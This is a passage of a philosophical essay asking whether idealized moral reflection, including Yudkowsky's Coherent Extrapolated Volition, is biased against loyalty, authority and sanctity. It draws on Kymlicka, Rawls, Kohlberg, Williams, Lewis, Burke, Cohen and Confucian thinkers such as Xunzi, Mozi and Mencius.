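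MacIntyre's argument is weakest where it moves from needing some community to owing loyalty to this one. People learn arithmetic from particular teachers, and they can correct those teachers later. MacIntyre also admits that patriotism is permanently dangerous, because the patriot can't question the nation as a continuing project, even though he need not support his government or the existing state. His example is Adam von Trott, who opposed Hitler while continuing to serve Germany and was executed after the 1944 assassination plot. MacIntyre answers that liberal morality is also dangerous, because a society may not hold together if its members are always ready to reason themselves out of their ties.

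So far the argument suits loyalty and authority better than sanctity. Disgust at eating dog meat is hardly part of anyone's identity, though keeping the Jewish dietary laws may well be. The Gospel Coalition's *The Problem with the Unencumbered Spiritual Self* offers a religious version of the argument. It quotes the conservative philosopher Roger Scruton's line that we are "bound by ties we never chose" and applies it to Christians who accept a church only on their own terms. For a believer who feels bound in this way, treating a holy obligation as one option among many means no longer regarding it as holy.

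### Questioning one tie at a time

The philosopher Will Kymlicka made the most influential liberal reply in *Liberalism, Community and Culture* (1989). He argues that liberals need only hold that any attachment can be questioned. They don't need to imagine a self without attachments. A woman can ask whether to remain a Catholic while taking for granted that she is a mother and a doctor, and a year later she can ask whether to remain a doctor. Each time, she compares lives that all include commitments.

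Sandel partly concedes that a person can reflect on her history and so gain some distance from it, though he calls the distance "always precarious and provisional". Kymlicka's argument requires no more than that. They then disagree about how much of herself a person can revise, and people do leave faiths and countries that once defined them.

Kymlicka, in his essay in Farrelly's collection, adds a moral reason for keeping every tie open to question. Communitarians want politics to build on a society's shared practices, but in America upper-class white men defined most of those practices and excluded other people. Suppose a woman grew up deferring to her father and brothers, and this deference is now part of who she is. A theory that protected constitutive attachments from reflection would also protect her subordination.

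Kymlicka's reply is a good answer to anyone who wants to forbid questions, but being able to question a tie is different from having to justify it. A son may consider whether he owes his father respect, find no argument either way, and go on respecting him. His continued respect is consistent with Kymlicka's reply. A procedure that dropped every attachment the son could give no reason for would rule it out, and that procedure would need a further defence.

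Kymlicka himself warns that if a state ranked ways of life after public debate, the result would be a "dictatorship of the articulate". Minorities would have to defend their customs in the majority's terms, and would misdescribe them to be understood. He is arguing for a neutral state, but the same could happen in an imagined debate about values if its rules recognized only certain kinds of reason.

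### Rawls's reply about political justice

Rawls answered the communitarians in *Justice as Fairness: Political not Metaphysical* (1985). He describes the original position as a device for working out fair terms between citizens who disagree about how to live. Someone who reasons as if she didn't know her religion isn't claiming that she could exist without it, just as someone playing Monopoly doesn't believe that she is a landlord. Rawls accepts that people may find it unthinkable to see themselves apart from certain convictions and loyalties, and claims only that their rights should not depend on these. For example, Saul of Tarsus changed profoundly when he became Paul the Apostle, but a just state would have gone on treating him as the same citizen.

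*Reassessing the Self* (2025) defends Rawls on similar lines, arguing that Sandel confuses the hypothetical choosers with Rawls's account of actual people. Kymlicka, by contrast, thinks Rawls conceded too much. If some people can't question their faith, it is unclear why they should care about a right to change it.

Rawls's reply works for a theory of justice, which can set attachments aside because it seeks terms that people with different attachments could share. It doesn't help a theory of what a person would value after reflection, because her attachments are part of what the theory is about. The communitarian objection therefore succeeds against Firth's ideal observer, who by definition has no special concern for any group. It largely fails against reflective equilibrium, Railton's advisor and CEV, which all begin with the values people already have. These three procedures could still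 favour liberals less obviously, through their idea of what counts as better thinking.

### Kohlberg's stages as a test case

Kohlberg's scale is psychologists' most famous attempt to measure how good people's moral thinking is. He asked people about dilemmas such as whether a man named Heinz should steal a drug he can't afford to save his wife's life. Kohlberg scored the reasons people gave, whichever answer they chose. People at the two lowest stages think about punishment or about what Heinz would get in return. At stage 3, they think about what a good husband would do, and at stage 4 about upholding the law and the social order. At stage 5, they appeal to rights and to rules that people could agree on, and at stage 6 to universal principles of justice.

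In Kohlberg's scheme, loyalty to those close to us belongs to stage 3 and respect for authority to stage 4, both below principled reasoning. *Relation between Social Conservatism* summarizes research in which conservatives tend to score lower than liberals on tests of moral reasoning, as do people in traditional cultures. *The Development of Political Reasoning* observes that conservative, liberal and egalitarian attitudes correspond strikingly to the three upper stages. Taken at face value, this correspondence would let psychologists rank political ideologies by the quality of the thinking behind them, but the article finds evidence only for "soft" political stages.

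In 1983, the psychologists Nicholas Emler, Stanley Renwick and Bernadette Malone tested whether moral reasoning scores reflect ability or politics. They used the Defining Issues Test, in which people read dilemmas like Heinz's and choose the most important considerations from a list. Left-wing students chose more principled considerations than right-wing students did. The researchers then had students retake the test as someone with different politics would. When right-wing students answered as radicals, their scores for principled reasoning rose.

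This should not happen on Kohlberg's theory, because a person who hasn't reached a stage can't reason at that level on request, just as a child who doesn't understand algebra can't solve equations by pretending to be her teacher. The conservative students evidently recognized the principled answers but had not chosen them as their own. Emler and his colleagues concluded that differences between adults on such tests are largely differences in political outlook. *Political involvement and socio-moral reasoning* repeated the exercise with politically active students and graduates in another political culture, and took its results as support for the same view.

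*A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach* counts the charge of politics "masquerading as cognitive development" among the main objections to Kohlberg, and his successors had answers to it. Scores on the Defining Issues Test rise as the same people grow older and continue their education, and they correlate with separate tests of how well people understand moral concepts. Politics alone would not obviously explain this, though universities may teach liberal attitudes along with moral concepts. The test does have a limitation. People only have to recognize good reasons, which is easier than producing them, so a student could pick the grandest phrases on the list without being able to reason that way. The paper is part of an effort to revise Kohlberg's theory, and the revised version no longer ties the highest level to one philosophy of justice. The criterion is now whether people base obligations on ideals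 that they can share with others and are willing to debate.

The 1983 experiment doesn't discredit the whole scale. A six-year-old couldn't raise her score by imitating a radical, and the move from fearing punishment to caring about other people is an advance by almost anyone's standards. The scale is more doubtful when it ranks adults who understand appeals to rights and still give more weight to law or family. They may have considered the principled answer and found it incomplete. *Relation between Social Conservatism* points out that someone who recognizes more values needs more moral competence to decide between them, so these adults may even have the harder task. If the designers of an ideal reflection used a scale like Kohlberg's to check whether a simulated person was thinking better, they would record the person's loss of deference as an improvement.

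### Whether CEV is loaded

Some of the wording in Yudkowsky's 2004 essay suggests that he already has a direction of moral improvement in mind, though the essay contains no such scale. He wants the extrapolation to include people's influence on one another, partly to capture social forces "contributing to niceness". He writes that humanity's moral ideas have improved greatly over a few thousand years, and that the extrapolation should run far enough to find which of today's practices will horrify us as slavery does now. His list of what he values in humanity includes compassion, fairness, sexuality, self-reliance and naughtiness, but not loyalty, duty or reverence. The programmers might appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the outcome before the system starts, and he imagines a judge chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness.

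His explanation of why people's wishes might agree is even less favourable to group loyalty. He says that Israelis and Palestinians hate each other, as do Indians and Pakistanis, and that these hatreds cancel out, while the wishes of Gandhi and Martin Luther King add up because both men loved everyone. On this account, universal concern has an advantage over partial concern even if nobody's loyalties weaken on reflection. The advantage is smaller if loyalty means love of one's own people without hatred of others. An Indian and a Pakistani patriot could both wish for everyone to be free to put their own country first, and those wishes would conflict only when the two countries wanted the same thing, such as control of a river.

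Yudkowsky's refusal to fix the result in advance counts against this objection. He considers extrapolating people's compassion but not their hatred, and decides instead to let their own wish to be better people determine which emotions to keep. He leaves out a bill of rights, although he expects humanity to want one, because "predetermining the outcome makes it a farce". He also dislikes the idea of giving wise and kind people more influence, which he thinks would disenfranchise the rest.

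Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and are afraid of making a mistake. He asks what advice he would give them and resolves to follow it himself. He would tell them to extrapolate all of humanity and not to check whether the result was Islamic, so he accepts that he must not check whether it is atheist. He also does not start from liberal individualism. He declines to begin with a system that gives each person a separate wish, because that would settle a moral question in advance, and because people's power to affect one another without consent is so deep a part of human life that he is reluctant to remove it.

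Kymlicka, in his essay in Farrelly's collection, distinguishes two ways a policy can be neutral. It is neutral in its *consequences* if it helps every way of life equally, and neutral in its *justification* if nobody adopted it in order to favour one way of life. Kymlicka says that liberals defend only neutrality of justification, since free choice will always leave some ways of life with fewer followers. CEV plainly isn't neutral in its consequences, but it comes close to neutrality of justification, because in most of the passages about moral progress Yudkowsky is stating what he expects, not instructing the system.

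The remark about niceness is an exception, since it gives a reason for including social influences at all. But niceness is not especially liberal, since it can also describe a son who never raises his voice to his father. The proposal's fallback plans are harder to defend as neutral. If extrapolating real people went badly, its author would consider starting from an idealized human with a push towards altruism, or from an imaginary civilization of exceptionally nice people. He limits himself to about three attempts, to avoid picking whichever result he likes.

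### A conservative objection to CEV

In an online essay, two alignment researchers who describe their beliefs as more conservative than those of most people in their field make the charge of bias directly. They define a liberal as someone who thinks a social barrier needs justifying, and a conservative as someone who thinks removing one needs justifying. In their view, proposals such as CEV assume that people's values will converge and treat lasting disagreement as a problem to solve. They argue instead that conflict between values gives life much of its structure and meaning. They would prefer AI that helps communities maintain their norms and settle their own disputes.

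A defender of CEV answered that Yudkowsky predicts agreement but doesn't require it. If people's values agreed only in part, the system would help with that part, and if they didn't agree at all, it would report failure. The design would work against conservatives only if people would become less conservative after learning more and talking longer. Many supporters expect that they would, but the design doesn't aim for it. The essay's co-author accepted that CEV could turn out this way, but objected that people value reaching a settlement themselves, and that working one out on their behalf might destroy this.

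Others doubted that conservatism would be possible. One critic argued that economic competition after superhuman AI arrives would eliminate old norms whatever anyone wanted. Another thought that people tolerate disagreement today largely because they depend on one another, and that powerful AI would end that dependence. Both may be right about what will happen to traditional values, but neither argument is about what people would conclude on reflection.

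The essay also replies implicitly to Kymlicka. It compares social rules to household rules. A child asks why she can't stay up late on a Friday, and then on a Saturday, and her parents can't defend any single bedtime very well. Each permission sets a precedent, but she can ask again after a refusal, so the rules disappear one by one. Questioning one tie at a time, which Kymlicka thought harmless, could remove them all in the same way if people may drop any tie they can't defend on its own but never have to defend dropping it. A fair procedure would apply the same test to keeping a tie and to dropping it. It would also test whether the person at the start of the series would see the person at the end, who has lost all her ties, as an improvement.

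The defender is right about the text, since Yudkowsky explicitly forbids forcing people's wishes to agree. But leaving people free where they disagree isn't neutral. If the superintelligence lets each son decide whether fathers deserve special respect, a liberal gets what he wanted, but a traditionalist who thinks such respect survives only where a whole village expects it doesn't, even if her extrapolated self keeps her values.

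## The objection that reflection destroys what traditions know

A traditionalist can accept that long questioning would lead most people to stop valuing loyalty, authority and sanctity, and still deny that this counts against those values. If people can know things they can't defend, questioning may make them give up knowledge as easily as it corrects their errors.

### Knowledge in an unreflective society

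Bernard Williams gives the most careful version of this argument in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He starts with "thick" concepts, which describe and evaluate at once. His examples include cowardice, brutality and gratitude, and sacrilege would be another. Calling an act sacrilege gives people a reason not to do it, but they can also misapply the word, for instance if the man they accuse spilled wine on an ordinary table rather than the altar. Williams questions some philosophers' view that such a word joins a neutral description to a separate expression of disapproval, because he doubts that anyone could work out from the description which new acts would count. To do that, an outsider has to imagine caring about what the believers care about.

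Williams then imagines a "hypertraditional" society, whose members all share the same thick concepts and never reflect on them, and asks whether they have ethical knowledge. To know something, a person must have a true belief that tracks the facts, so that she would have believed something else if the facts had been different. A villager who uses her concepts carefully seems to meet these conditions, because she withdraws the charge of sacrilege when she learns about the table.

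When the villagers start to reflect, they ask for the first time whether theirs is a good way to live compared with others. People who ask this often stop using their old concepts and turn to more general ones, such as "right". Facts do not guide the use of these general concepts in the same way, and Williams thinks that judgments made with them can hardly ever be knowledge. So the villagers lose some knowledge and gain none of the same kind. Williams concludes that in ethics "reflection can destroy knowledge".

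He means that they have lost the ability to form such beliefs, not that their true beliefs have become false or that they never had the knowledge. Moore (2003), in *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection*, quotes a later example of his, the concept of chastity, which modern societies have given up or drifted away from. A historian today can tell which acts the Victorians would have called unchaste, and when they used the word correctly, without being willing to call anyone unchaste herself.

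### Whether it was knowledge

Critics object that what people lose in this way was never knowledge. Suppose the villagers imply, when they call an act sacrilege, that it is right to punish whoever did it. If that is false, their judgments were never quite true, however carefully they checked which table it was. Williams agrees that this would follow if the villagers were trying to discover the truth about values, as early astronomers did about the stars. He prefers to see their judgments as part of a way of living, which need not imply answers to questions nobody has raised. Someone who believes in moral truths independent of any way of living, as Huemer does, has no reason to accept this view.

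Sacrilege is a harder case for Williams than loyalty because calling an act sacrilege may imply that a god is angry, while calling a soldier disloyal or a son undutiful implies nothing of the kind. Williams accepts that magic makes claims about causes, and that outsiders can show these to be false. If "sacrilege" does imply an angry god, an atheist will likewise say that nobody ever knew an act to be sacrilege.

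Moore considers an objection based on Williams's own book about Descartes, where Williams argues that knowledge is of what is there anyway. If two people both have knowledge, it must therefore be possible to step back and see how their judgments fit into one world. Stepping back is a kind of reflection, so knowledge should survive reflection. Moore replies that we can recognize other people's knowledge without sharing it. In 1960 people knew that nobody had ever walked on the moon. We can see that they knew it, but we can't know it ourselves, because it is no longer true.

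This makes the idea of lost knowledge coherent, but it doesn't show that people lose the knowledge without discovering a mistake. The passage of time doesn't reveal any error in what people believed in 1960, whereas in ethics, on Moore's account, reflection leads people to abandon a concept by showing that some belief which gave the concept its point was false. Suppose people valued chastity partly because they thought that unchaste women had sickly children. When they learn otherwise, they have found a mistake in the support for the concept, which counts against the concept even though the mistake isn't in any particular judgment. If they simply drifted away from the concept, a traditionalist can fairly say that its loss is no evidence against it.

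Williams thought there was more to be said for unspoken, traditional understanding than most progressives allow, but that suppressing reflection to protect it would be disastrous. He compares this to a woman whose children have disrupted her life trying to get her old life back by killing them. He also didn't think that having ethical knowledge is always best, since people who lose it may come to understand history and human nature better. Later he asked why so many philosophers care whether ethics is knowledge. *The Ethical Philosophy of Bernard Williams* recalls his example of a professor whom uniformed thugs drag out of her office. She correctly tells them that what they are doing is sadistic, but it is unclear what difference the truth of her remark makes. A priest who correctly identifies sacrilege is in a similar position when speaking to people who don't use the word.

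### Reform from within

The Christian writer C. S. Lewis defended traditional morality in *The Abolition of Man* (1943) by arguing that there is an objective moral law, which he called the Tao, and that all the great traditions have broadly recognized it. He therefore can't use Williams's argument, which works only if traditional judgments are not attempts to find moral truth.

Lewis accepts that people may improve this law, but only from inside: "From within the Tao itself comes the only authority to modify the Tao." For example, Confucius taught that we should not do to others what we would not want done to us. Lewis thinks the Christian rule, to do for others what we would want done for us, is a real advance because anyone who accepted the older rule could see the point of the new one. He thinks a reformer who rejects the whole tradition has no such support for a new rule. McPherson (2017),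 in *Traditional Morality and Sacred Values*, quotes Lewis's claim that new moral systems consist of fragments torn from the old one, so their rebellion is like that of branches against the tree. On this view, Singer took benevolence from traditional morality and then used it to dismiss filial duty, which has the same source. Singer can reply that even if he learned a principle from a tradition, its justification need not depend on that tradition.

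Lewis's other argument concerns power. A Roman father who believes that it is noble to die for one's country, and teaches his son so, is passing on a standard that binds them both. Lewis compares him to an old bird teaching a young one to fly. A father who teaches this without believing it, because he finds it useful for sons to think so, is more like a poultry-keeper, who shapes his birds for purposes they know nothing about. Lewis feared that science would one day let a single generation, or a few "conditioners" within it, decide what all later generations would value. If the conditioners thought of values as mere natural facts, they would have only their own impulses to guide them.

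In an essay on Lewis's book, Carlsmith takes this fear seriously because advanced AI might give some people that kind of power. The programmers in Yudkowsky's proposal remind him of the conditioners, and he notes that extrapolating the wishes of everyone alive would still let one generation's preferences govern all later ones. But he thinks Lewis's argument has serious flaws. Even if people who deny objective values must become tyrants, that is no evidence that objective values exist. Lewis's reasoning also implies that ordinary parents who doubt that morality is objective are tyrants, since a small child has few settled values and her parents can't avoid shaping them.

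Carlsmith also denies that choosing someone's values makes that person a slave. Suppose you can create either Bob, who will love joy, or Alice, who will care only about paperclips. If you create Bob, he will act on his own values as freely as anyone else, since nobody chooses the causes of their own character. It would be different if Alice already existed and you broke into her house and rewired her brain. Carlsmith thinks that consent, understanding and the freedom to walk away distinguish persuasion from conditioning, whether or not there are moral truths.

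This helps explain why a devout woman might resent extrapolation. If she agrees to hear arguments against her faith and they persuade her, nobody has conditioned her. If a machine instead predicts that they would persuade her and acts on the prediction, she has never heard the arguments, even though the machine hasn't altered her brain.

Like Lewis, Williams recommends restraint towards the future, but for nearly the opposite reason. He thinks only someone who believed her values were objective could be confident in fixing them for distant generations, and that this belief is mistaken. Williams would hand down free inquiry and the habit of reflection, and leave those generations to decide the rest. He admits this is not neutral, because a society devoted to experiments in living excludes some ways of life, perhaps including those most worth living.

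### Customs that work for unknown reasons

The statesman Edmund Burke made the classic case for trusting custom in *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790). He thought each person's private stock of reason is small, and people do better to draw on what nations have accumulated over centuries. In a 1782 speech, which McPherson quotes, he had already said that the individual is foolish but the species is wise.

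The English philosopher Michael Oakeshott explained why people can't always write such wisdom down. His essay *Rationalism in Politics* (1947) distinguishes technical knowledge, which a book can contain, from practical knowledge, which exists only in use. People learn practical knowledge by working beside someone who has it. A cookery book is little use to a person who has never cooked. Oakeshott thought that rationalists recognize only technical knowledge, and so assume that a custom without a stated justification has no justification. A granddaughter may know how to correct an old man's failing memory without humiliating him, but not be able to say what rule she follows. A procedure for reflection that kept only what she could state would lose that skill.

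The anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives two examples in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Bitter manioc, a root that many people in the Amazon depend on, contains enough cyanide to poison them. Tukanoan women in Colombia scrape, grate and wash it, separate the fibre and starch from the liquid, and leave the solids for two days before baking them. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate illness, but the remaining cyanide could poison people over years. A clever woman who demanded a reason for each step would probably drop most of them, save hours of work every day, and see nothing go wrong for a long time. In Fiji, Henrich found that pregnant and breastfeeding women avoid several kinds of fish that can carry a toxin. Many couldn't say why, and some guessed at reasons, such as that eating shark would give the baby rough skin.

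These women resemble Haidt's students, who insisted that incest was wrong but ran out of reasons. Henrich's examples show that someone in that position may be right. But the examples count more against ordinary reasoning than against idealized reflection, because an ideal reasoner has full information and would know about the cyanide. She could improve on the custom by testing which roots were safe. Oakeshott's point is harder to answer, because knowing every fact about grandfathers wouldn't give an ideal reasoner the granddaughter's tact.

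A custom can also work without being right. A practice can spread because it helps a group survive, and raiding the neighbours may do that, just as preparing manioc properly does. Even if a taboo has kept people alive for a thousand years, we still need a moral reason to approve of it.

### Keeping what already exists

The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a kind of conservatism that doesn't depend on hidden wisdom. Quigley (2024) explains in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* that Cohen thought it wrong to destroy something valuable merely to replace it with something slightly better. Cohen argued that we should care about particular valuable things and not just the total amount of value, that we have personal ties to things already part of our lives, and that it is repugnant to take nothing as given. Suppose careful reflection would lead a village to exchange its burial rites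 for a ceremony that comforts mourners a little more. Cohen's view gives the villagers a reason to refuse, even if they agree that the new ceremony is better.

Samuel Scheffler objected that caring about particular things doesn't favour those that already exist. A painter can care about individual pictures and still destroy an old one to make another. Jacob Nebel raised a different problem. If somebody had just replaced All Souls, Cohen's Oxford college, with something slightly better, and Cohen could restore the college by pressing a button, a conservative would surely want to press it. But Cohen's principle protects the replacement, because that is now what exists. Applied to values, the principle would support a woman's reverence until she lost it, and then support whatever outlook had replaced it.

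Quigley avoids this by basing the preference on attachment, which fades gradually after a loss, and by arguing that some attachment is good for people. Someone always ready to exchange her husband for a slightly better one would probably be less happy than someone content with hers. Attachment could give a woman who has recently lost her faith a reason to return to it, but it gives much less reason to her granddaughter, who grew up without that faith. The preference is also limited, so it doesn't justify keeping a custom that does serious harm.

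### Sacred values as perceptions

McPherson makes the stronger claim that people perceive something real through traditional morality. For him, a sacred value deserves reverence and places strong demands on how people act, often by ruling out some acts whatever their benefits. He rejects Haidt's use of disgust to explain sanctity because it leaves out the sense that the object is worthy of reverence. He also thinks that people who accepted this explanation would find it harder to experience anything as sacred. If he is right, giving people full information about the origins of sanctity might weaken it, even if the explanation they came to believe were wrong.

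One of McPherson's examples is rape. He argues that if sexual ethics were only about consent, we couldn't explain why rape is so much worse than forcing someone at gunpoint to eat an apple. He thinks the explanation requires an idea like desecration. Most people would think it a grave wrong to rape an unconscious woman who never found out, and the terror and lasting injury that a liberal might point to in other cases don't account for that. Many liberals may therefore rely on something close to sanctity in cases they feel sure about, which gives some reason to expect part of it to survive reflection.

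McPherson also argues that traditions "in good order" converge on a common morality, with similar limits on killing, sexual conduct, theft and disloyalty. Williams thought that human nature doesn't settle enough of morality to produce this convergence, and that Aristotle's list of virtues plainly differs from a modern one. McPherson replies that basic human needs have changed little, so anyone still has reason to want courage, moderation and friendship. That is plausible, but liberals want these too, and traditions differ most on the disputed parts of traditional morality, such as rules about food and burial.

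Traditions disagree even about McPherson's central example. He says that traditional morality absolutely forbids killing innocent people, whatever their disabilities, and he cites Aristotle for the view that some acts are always wrong. But Aristotle recommended a law against rearing deformed children. McPherson could reply that Greek morality was not in good order on this point, but he would then need some test of good order besides agreement between traditions.

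### Slavery and caste

Aristotle also defended slavery, which many of the traditions Lewis admired accepted for centuries. Caste in India lasted at least as long, supported by elaborate rules of purity. If a custom's age is evidence of hidden wisdom, it is evidence of wisdom in slavery and caste too. A rule against demanding reasons for customs would also forbid slaves to demand reasons for slavery.

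Defenders of tradition can reply that they offer only a presumption in its favor, not a guarantee. Burke himself drafted a plan to regulate slavery and gradually end it. McPherson wants people to correct their traditions piece by piece, and cites the philosopher John McDowell's comparison to sailors rebuilding their ship at sea. This is sensible advice about how to make changes, but people still have to know which parts of a tradition are wrong. Lewis would leave that judgment to those who understand the tradition's spirit. In the dispute over American slavery, Christians on both sides claimed to understand it. The abolitionists had the better argument, since slaveholders would not have wanted to be treated as they treated their slaves. But the abolitionists won that argument by demanding consistency, which critics of tradition also demand.

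A more useful reply is to look at why a custom has lasted. Williams thinks we should ask whether people accept the justification for a hierarchy only because of the power it justifies. The women who prepare manioc also eat it, so the survival of their method is some evidence that it works for them. Slavery survived because owners had weapons and legal backing, so its survival is mainly evidence of their power. A custom's age is stronger evidence in its favor when the people it burdens could have changed it or left.

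The test relies on fairness, but traditionalists value fairness too. The test doesn't protect the binding intuitions as a group. A wife who defers to her husband never becomes the husband, and under a strict caste system a low-caste labourer never becomes a Brahmin. Respect for elderly parents does better, because a son who gives it can hope to receive it from his own children.

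## Traditions in which cultivation deepens reverence and filial duty

Confucian teachers made self-examination one of their customs, whereas Burke and Oakeshott feared that too much questioning would wear customs away. The teachers expected a son to examine himself for decades, until respect for his father came without effort. If their students really did reflect, and became more reverent by doing so, then reflection does not always lead people to discard binding values.

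### From obedience to desire

The *Analects* is a collection of sayings and conversations that followers of Confucius (551–479 BCE) compiled over several centuries. In it, a disciple called Master Zeng asks himself every day whether he has been loyal in planning for others, been trustworthy with friends, and practised what his teacher passed on. Confucius says that people who study without reflecting get lost, and that people who reflect without studying get into trouble.

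Passage 2.4 describes where this leads. Confucius set his heart on learning at fifteen, took his stand at thirty and was free of confusion at forty. At fifty he knew what Heaven commanded, and at sixty he could hear it willingly. At seventy, he says, "I follow the desires of my heart and do not overstep the bounds." In *The Analects of Confucius*, Eno (2015) says this passage was probably added later, so it is better evidence of what the school hoped for than of Confucius's own life.

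The bounds come from ritual (*li*), which covers sacrifices and court ceremony as well as everyday manners. Confucius doesn't think it is enough to observe them resentfully. When a disciple asks about filial piety, he complains that people now take it to mean only feeding their parents, though they also feed their dogs and horses. He tells another disciple that the difficult part is the expression on one's face while serving them.

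Reflective equilibrium adjusts judgments and principles. Confucius's students also trained their feelings through practice, and they left most of the standard of conduct unchanged. This makes it hard to interpret Confucius's statement that at seventy he could follow his desires without overstepping the bounds. A man may stop wanting to overstep them because he has come to see their point, or because fifty-five years of practice have removed the wish.

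### Ritual without spirits

Xunzi, a Confucian of the third century BCE, had a theory of how ritual changes people. He thought human nature was bad. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he meant that people will do harm if they follow their inborn impulses without reflecting on and moderating them. In the passages that Seiwert introduces in *Xunzi*, people are born with desires, fight over the means to satisfy them, and end up poor. The ancient kings hated this disorder, so they devised rituals that gave each person a share and kept desires in balance with the supply of goods.

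Xunzi explains mourning in a similar way. A son may be enjoying himself with friends when he suddenly thinks of his dead father and can hardly breathe. If he represses the feeling, it stays frustrated, but sacrifice lets him express it. He fasts, sweeps the temple, and sets out food and wine as though someone would taste them. Afterwards he bows the guests out, changes his clothes and weeps as though someone had really departed.

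Xunzi did not believe that spirits came to eat the food offered in sacrifices. He thought nature followed constant laws, and that rain after a prayer means nothing because it also rains when nobody prays. He wrote that educated people regard the ceremonies as a human practice, while ordinary people think they are serving ghosts. Yet the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Xunzi (Hsün Tzu, c. 310—c. 220 B.C.E.)* points out that he never suggested giving up the sacrifices.

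Xunzi did not believe in gods, thought that human beings had invented the rites, and had a theory of why they did so. He still thought a good son should weep at the altar, whereas many people who stopped believing in gods also stopped revering their shrines. His case is therefore useful for considering how full information would affect sanctity.

Xunzi's account of mourning suggests that he valued ritual as more than a tool for social order. He describes sacrifice as an expression of the highest love and reverence, and a drug that cured grief would express neither. Nor is a son who weeps in mourning trying to keep the peace. Xunzi's account of how ritual began fits the purely instrumental reading better, and on that reading reflection kept sanctity merely as a means.

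Two American philosophers have defended related ideas for secular readers. Paul Woodruff's *Reverence* (2001), which draws on ancient Greece as well as China, describes reverence as the capacity to feel awe, respect and shame when these are the right feelings. Woodruff thinks it begins with an understanding of human limits, so an atheist can have it and a religious fanatic can lack it. Amy Olberding, in *The Wrong of Rudeness* (2019), admits that she is strongly tempted to be rude and turns to Confucius and Xunzi for reasons to resist. She argues that small courtesies express respect for other people and train us to feel it.

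Woodruff and Olberding had every alternative available to them when they argued for these views, so they show that a modern reader can reason her way towards ritual. They offer less support for hierarchy, because Woodruff mainly wants reverence to restrain the powerful and Olberding wants good manners towards everybody. Neither gives a father much authority over his son.

### A son's duty to object

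Confucian training can more plausibly be called reflection because it teaches people to object to wrongdoing as well as to obey. In the *Classic of Filial Piety*, a short text that Chinese schoolchildren studied for centuries, a disciple asks whether a son who simply obeys his father is filial. "What words are these!" Confucius replies in the Chinese Text Project's translation, *Filial Piety in Relation to Reproof and Remonstrance*. He says that in ancient times a king with seven ministers willing to argue with him would keep his kingdom even if he governed badly. Likewise, a father whose son will argue with him won't sink into wrongdoing, so a son must object when his father is about to do wrong.

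*Way of the Son*, a chapter of Xunzi's book available on the Chinese Text Project, ranks doing right above obeying one's father. A filial son disobeys when obedience would put his parents in danger, bring them disgrace, or make them behave like animals. In each case he disobeys for their sake, out of the same duty that normally makes him obey.

Suppose the father in the quarrel about money plans to cheat his sister out of her inheritance. His son has to tell him that this is wrong, but still may not call him a worthless old fool. This keeps the intuition that insulting one's father is especially bad but drops the assumption that fathers are always right.

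This criticism has limits. In passage 4.18 of the *Analects*, as translated in 5000yan's *Filial Remonstrance and the Art of Gentle Persuasion*, a son should object gently, and if his parents ignore him, he should stay reverent and not oppose them. In another passage, a ruler boasts of a subject so upright that he reported his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius answers that where he comes from, upright fathers and sons cover up for each other. Huang (2017), in *Why an Upright Son Does Not Disclose His Father Stealing a Sheep*, argues that the son keeps quiet in public because this gives him the best chance of correcting his father in private. That makes the passage easier to defend, though the sheep's owner may wait a long time for redress.

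The more serious limit is that sons could question a father's actions but not whether fathers should have this position. Eno notes that the passages on filial piety concern sons, and that early Confucians seem to assume that only men matter in public life. Mencius, the most influential Confucian after Confucius, describes a mother who tells her daughter on her wedding day never to disobey her husband and gives her no instructions about when to object.

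### Mozi's challenge and Mencius's reply

Careful reflection also led some people in ancient China away from Confucian ritual. Mozi, who taught around 430 BCE, and his followers were the first Chinese thinkers to search explicitly for objective moral standards, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mohism*. Mozi criticized Confucian funeral customs, under which a son was supposed to mourn a parent for three years, living in a hut, sleeping on straw with a lump of earth for a pillow, and eating so little that he might need a stick to walk.

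In the Chinese Text Project's *Simplicity in Funerals III*, Mozi asks whether elaborate funerals and long mourning make a country richer, more populous or better governed. Mourners can't farm, so he compares seeking wealth through long mourning to forbidding people to plough and then expecting a harvest. He recommends a coffin three inches thick, three shrouds and a quick return to work.

An opponent asks Mozi why gentlemen keep holding expensive funerals if the practice is not right. Mozi answers that people mistake what is habitual for what is right. He cites one tribe that ate its first-born sons and another that burned its dead parents and thought good sons did this. Singer takes almost the same argument from Herodotus, but Mozi uses it to attack expensive funerals, not filial piety itself. He assumes that a good son makes his parents better off, and he denies that burying the family's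 wealth helps them.

Mozi blamed the wars of his time on partiality, people's greater concern for their own families and states. He thought people should care about their friends' parents as much as their own, and that this would serve filial piety better because others would look after their parents in return.

Mencius, who lived in the fourth century BCE, agreed that concern should spread outward but disagreed about how. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mencius* describes his conversation with a king who had spared an ox on its way to slaughter because it looked as frightened as an innocent man going to his execution. Mencius points out that the king's own subjects are suffering from his wars and taxes. The king should notice that their case resembles the ox's, but he must also feel the same compassion for them and change his policies. Mencius calls this "reflection", and it has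 to start from a feeling the king already has.

For most people, moral concern starts with the family. Mencius tells the king to treat the old people of his own family as they deserve, and then to extend this to other people's. Singer also starts with kin and moves outward by comparing cases, but he concludes that the first attachment was a bias, and Mencius doesn't. If concern for strangers comes from love of parents, someone who reasoned her way out of that love would be removing the source of her concern for strangers.

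Mencius used this idea against a Mohist named Yi Zhi, who preached equal concern for all but had given his own parents a lavish funeral. He asked whether Yi Zhi really loved a neighbour's baby as much as his own nephew, and accused him of giving morality two roots when Heaven had given it one. This is a weak argument against impartial concern, since the fact that people love their nephews more doesn't show that they should. *Normative Theory in the Mencius* reads it as a narrower complaint about psychology, that the Mohists had universal concern and family feeling side by side when the first should grow out of the second.

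The Mohists doubted that people's feelings were fixed. Mozi reported that King Ling of Chu liked slender waists, and that his subjects therefore ate only one meal a day, until they could not walk without leaning on a wall. If a ruler's approval can change people this much, their feelings are poor evidence of human nature. The reverence of a well-trained Confucian is then also poor evidence of what reflection would produce, because the same pressures might have made him revere almost anything.

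### The May Fourth writers

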